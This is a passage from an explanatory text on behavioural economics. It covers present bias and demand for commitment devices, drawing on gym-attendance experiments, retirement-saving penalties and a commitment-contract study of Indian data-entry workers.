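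This would explain how people who see no need for commitment end up with a lot of it. Laibson supports the idea with a model and everyday examples, but he does not test it directly. Employers would want deadlines even if their workers had no present bias, to coordinate the work. As he acknowledges, ratings can be misleading, and nobody enforces deadlines for chores at home.

Track records are especially unhelpful for retirement saving because the benefits arrive decades after people choose a job. Current employees can say whether they like working at a firm, but not whether its pension will be enough. Laibson sees this as a natural case for government action, including compulsory saving through Social Security, the American public pension system.

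Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Illiquidity*, calculate how strict compulsory saving should be when people are naive about their present bias and have unpredictable needs. If everyone had the same β, the best penalty for early withdrawal would be close to 1 − β, or 30% for a β of 0.7. If β varies between households, the best system is close to a combination of two accounts, one people can use at any time and one they cannot touch until retirement. American retirement accounts usually charge a 10% penalty. In 2010, households under 55 withdrew about 41 cents early for every dollar they paid in, and about half of that was exempt from the penalty.

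## What do gym experiments show about who commits?

Savings experiments can show who accepts a commitment, but they seldom show how well those people predict their own behavior. This is easier to study with exercise because gyms record every visit. Researchers can ask people how often they expect to go, offer them money or a contract, and compare their predictions with their actual visits. Most gym users overestimate how often they will go, and signing a commitment contract is a poor indicator of who realizes this.

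### Members who pay for visits they never make

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid the full monthly fee of over $70 went an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months. They paid $17.27 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money with passes.

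A flat fee might serve as a commitment, because each visit is free once a member has paid it. But it is not a pure commitment, because it is also cheaper for anyone who expects to go more than about eight times a month.

Gym users seem to expect to go often. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 of them in a shopping mall how often they would go in the next month, and they said 9.5 times on average. The club members, who were different people, went 4.2 times a month. When asked to imagine going only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass to a $70 monthly fee. Some of the other 18 may have wanted the fee as a commitment, but most people probably join because they think they will go often.

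The way members cancelled is stronger evidence of naivety. On average, more than two full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and her cancellation, which cost her $187 in fees, although she could cancel simply by sending a letter or going in person. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 would put this off for about five days, and one with a β of 0.5 for less than 15 days. A naive person with a β of 0.7 would take about as long as the members did, but so would someone who has no present bias and overestimates how efficiently she will deal with chores.

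Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, compared how often people predicted they would go to the gym with how often they went. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly use a gym, and showed them coupons that would pay $1 to $7 for every visit in a particular week. For each coupon, participants said how often they would go if they had it and how much cash they would accept instead. Participants predicted one to two more visits a week than they made.

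On average, participants valued the coupons at no more than the money they expected to earn. Someone who knew she had a self-control problem might pay more than that, because a coupon would get her to the gym. Acland and Levy therefore suggest naivety as one reason few people want commitment. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that participants recognized about a third of their bias, so that a person with a β of 0.7 would have a β̂ of 0.9. Misjudged free time may also have contributed, since participants' forecasts for the same weeks fell by about 0.7 visits between the start of term and a month later.

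New members also overestimate how often they will go. In a trial that Quartz described in *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, 836 people who had just joined a gym predicted an average of three visits a week. After eight weeks, they were going about once a week.

### A contract with earned money

If people overestimate themselves this much, the theory implies that few should want a commitment contract, and that those who do should be more self-aware than the rest. In *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. They paid a randomly chosen group $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to three visits a week for four weeks. They then offered a commitment contract to about half of this group, 346 people.

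Anyone who signed promised not to go more than 14 days without a gym visit over the next eight weeks. They chose how much money to stake, could use what they had just earned, and would lose the stake to charity if they broke the promise. The other half of the paid group received almost the same encouragement to make the promise but could not stake money on it.

Only 12% signed, staking an average of $58, and 63% of them kept the promise. But from week 14 to the end of the year, after the contracts had expired, the whole group offered a contract went to the gym 25% more than a control group did. Employees who had received only the payments were back near the control group's level. The published version reports effects several years later. Royer and colleagues do not know why the effect lasted. The contract may have kept people going long enough to form a habit, or given them the idea of making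 their own commitments.

According to the American Economic Association's *When do financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (2016), very few employees who belonged to the gym but rarely used it signed the contract, though they seemed to need it most. Frequent users were much more likely to sign. They already went at least once a fortnight, as the contract required, so signing carried almost no risk for them.

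Overconfidence also seemed to increase take-up. Among employees who exercised less than they wanted to, those who thought they had at least a 50% chance of reaching their exercise target in the next month were about 10 percentage points more likely to sign. No one in the control group with that much confidence reached their target. This comparison covers only 155 people, and Royer and colleagues had not planned it in advance.

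### People who commit to going more and to going less

Royer, Stehr and Sydnor then joined Carrera and another economist to find out why people accept commitment contracts. They offered 1,248 members of a university-affiliated fitness centre in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so choosing it means staking $80 on reaching the target.

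When the target was eight visits, 64% of participants chose the conditional payment. The share fell to 49% for a target of 12 and 32% for a target of 16. Earlier experiments with house money found similar rates, and researchers have usually read such rates as evidence that many people know about their present bias.

Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contracts, which paid $80 only if a member went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% of members accepted these. A member might want to limit her exercise or to make sure she exercises more, but not both. Yet nearly half of the members who accepted a contract to go at least a certain number of times also accepted one to go fewer than that number. Members who accepted one kind of contract were more likely than others to accept the other kind.

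Members do not seem to have confused the two offers. Those who expected to go often were more likely to accept the contracts to go more and less likely to accept the contracts to go less. Inattention also explains little, since excluding people who failed simple checks lowered take-up of the contracts to go less only from 31% to 30%. Members whose expected visits were two or four above the limit accepted these contracts nearly as often as everyone else. Many people therefore accepted terms they had reason to think they would break.

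People may also accept both contracts because they misjudge what a complicated offer is worth to them, or because they feel pressure to say yes or assume that a researcher would only offer something worthwhile. A general habit of accepting offers would lead people to take both, but a wish to please the researchers by exercising more would not.

When few people want a commitment contract, random mistakes raise take-up, because many more people can accept it by mistake than refuse it by mistake. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and that everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option. Of every 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 who want the contract accept it, and so do 95 of the 950 who don't want it. Take-up is 14%, almost three times the true demand, and about two-thirds of those who accept do so by mistake.

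This could explain why take-up in experiments can be high even though the theory implies that almost nobody should want a contract when the future is uncertain. It would also explain why the same people accept opposite contracts, since those most prone to error will make the most mistakes of both kinds.

### Measuring self-knowledge without a contract

A yes-or-no choice is therefore a poor measure of how well people know themselves. Carrera and colleagues developed an alternative, the behaviour change premium. This is the extra amount a person would pay for an incentive because it changes her future behaviour, above what the incentive would be worth to someone without present bias.

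The researchers asked gym members to consider payments of $1 to $12 for each visit. For each payment, members predicted how often they would go and stated the largest guaranteed sum they would give up to have the incentive. Suppose a member expects to go 12 times at $2 a visit and 13 times at $3. Without present bias, the extra dollar per visit would be worth about $12.50 to her: $12 from the visits she would make anyway, and about 50 cents from the thirteenth after accounting for the effort of going. If she would give up $14.50 for the extra dollar per visit, the $2 difference is her behaviour change premium.

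In general, let a(p) be the number of visits she expects to make at a payment of p, and w(p) the most she would pay for that incentive. For an increase of Δ in the payment, the premium per dollar is

[w(p + Δ) − w(p)]/Δ − [a(p) + a(p + Δ)]/2

If b is the later benefit of a visit, the model of present bias implies that this is approximately

(1 − β̂)(b + p + Δ/2) × [a(p + Δ) − a(p)]/Δ

The last factor is the number of visits she expects each extra dollar to add, and the other factors give the value of each added visit. In advance, she values the benefits of a visit at b + p, but she expects to go on the day only if the effort is at most β̂(b + p). A visit that the incentive only just persuades her to make takes exactly that much effort, so its net value to her in advance is (1 − β̂)(b + p). If β̂ is 1, this value is zero, and so is the premium.

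Mistakes distort this measure less because people can value an incentive too low as well as too high, and these errors cancel out on average. Individual errors were common, and a third of the calculated premiums were negative. The average premium was $1.20 for each dollar of incentive. Since members expected each dollar to add 0.67 visits, they were willing to pay about $1.78 to get themselves to make one more visit. These figures exclude the first dollar of incentive, which members valued unusually highly, perhaps because they felt pressure to accept any incentive.

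So members knew something about their present bias, but they still overestimated how often they would go to the gym. They predicted 11.5 visits in four weeks without an incentive, while those who received none made 7.2. With an incentive of $7 a visit, they predicted 17.7 and made 13.3.

Carrera and colleagues combine these measurements in a model in which the effort of going varies randomly from day to day. They infer β̂ from the premium, and use the gap between predicted and actual visits to estimate how far β is below β̂. From how attendance responds to payments, they infer how much the effort varies and how much members value a visit. Their average estimates are a β of 0.55, a β̂ of 0.84 and a later benefit of $9.66 a visit. Members therefore recognized 36% of their bias (0.16/0.45), close to Acland and Levy's estimate of a third. If they had recognized all of it, they would have paid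 at least $4.35 for each additional visit.

### Does self-knowledge lead people to commit?

In the second and third waves of the experiment, a randomly chosen half of the members saw a graph of their past visits before answering any questions. They also learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This information lowered members' forecasts of their own attendance and raised the behaviour change premium by $1.36, from $0.66. The model's estimate of β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while its estimates of β and of the benefit of a visit hardly changed.

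The rise in the premium suggests that members had learned about their present bias, because they would have had no reason to pay more for help if they had learned only how busy they would be.

The same information made members significantly less likely to accept the contracts to visit the gym more, as the theory predicts under uncertainty. The most overconfident members, those who most overestimated their visits, were more likely to accept.

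Members with a higher premium were only slightly more likely to accept a contract to go more, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of the premium. Excluding everyone who also accepted a contract to go less did not help to identify the members with a high premium. Estimates of β and β̂ were only a little lower for members who accepted a contract to go more than for everyone else.

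### What the contracts did for the people who took them

In the last wave, the researchers gave the 12-visit contract to a random third of members, almost regardless of whether they had chosen it. It raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had chosen it and by 4.0 among those who had turned it down. Of the members who had chosen it, 35% missed the target and lost the $80.

This comes to an average loss of $28. At $9.66 each, 3.5 more visits would bring about $34 in later benefits, but members also had to spend time and effort on them. Taking all of this into account, Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose the 12-visit contract ended up $18.69 worse off on average. The estimated losses for the 8-visit and 16-visit contracts were $7.91 and $10.51. Their model uses about 2.5 additional visits for the 12-visit contract, fewer than they found in the experiment, so it may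 overstate the loss.

The losses are smaller than these figures suggest if the forfeited money benefits someone else. With such transfers excluded, the contracts do slightly more good than harm, but paying everyone $1.90 a visit would do better. It would raise average attendance by as much as offering the 12-visit contract, with a net gain of $4.39 per person. The payment encourages everyone equally every day, whereas a contract changes the behaviour only of those who sign it and concentrates their extra visits at the end of the month, when they must go even on difficult days.

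### Objections to the gym results

The researchers supplied the $80, and people may be more careless with money they have never held. When Royer and colleagues offered employees a contract that staked money they had earned or already owned, only 12% accepted, although that contract also differed from the $80 one in other ways. The gym results are therefore a poor guide to how many people would stake their own money.

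The choices between the contracts and the certain $80 also had at most a 1% chance of taking effect. Members did not know the exact odds, but they knew the researchers were more likely to select smaller payments. Some may have given these questions little thought. Reddinger's workers, too, answered differently when their choices were unlikely to count. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes might reduce errors, and that their estimates apply to one gym and one set of contracts. But 95% of their participants answered two numeracy questions correctly, so people in other experiments may well make more mistakes.

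The estimated losses also depend on a judgement about welfare. Carrera and colleagues judge what is good for a person by what she wants in advance, which some economists dispute. Giving weight to what she wants on the day would not make the contracts worthwhile, because the extra exercise would then be worth less relative to the effort. It would also weaken the case for paying people to go to the gym.

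### Learning from repeated offers

The gym members chose their contracts once, before trying any of them. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a year-long experiment in which data-entry workers in India got much more practice. The study had 102 participants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. The workers earned a small sum for each field they entered correctly. They could also choose a penalty contract, which paid nothing extra if they met their target. Using it increased output by as much as an 18% rise in the rate per field would have.

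Kaur and colleagues also measured present bias independently of the contracts. A worker with present bias should try harder as payday approaches, because the reward for her effort is closer. The researchers assigned paydays at random, so they could see whose output rose most before payday. These workers were also more likely to choose the penalty contract. As Carrera and colleagues point out, this relationship appeared only after workers had faced the choice repeatedly, which suggests that their early decisions contained many mistakes.

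After two months, workers with a large payday effect were 20 percentage points, or 73%, more likely to choose the contract than those with a small one, according to *What is the importance of self-control at work?*, a summary by IDP, a Brazilian university. This implies that about 47% of the first group and 27% of the second chose it. The choice of contract had become a better indicator of present bias as workers gained experience, but more than a quarter of those who showed little sign of present bias still chose a contract that could only reduce their pay.
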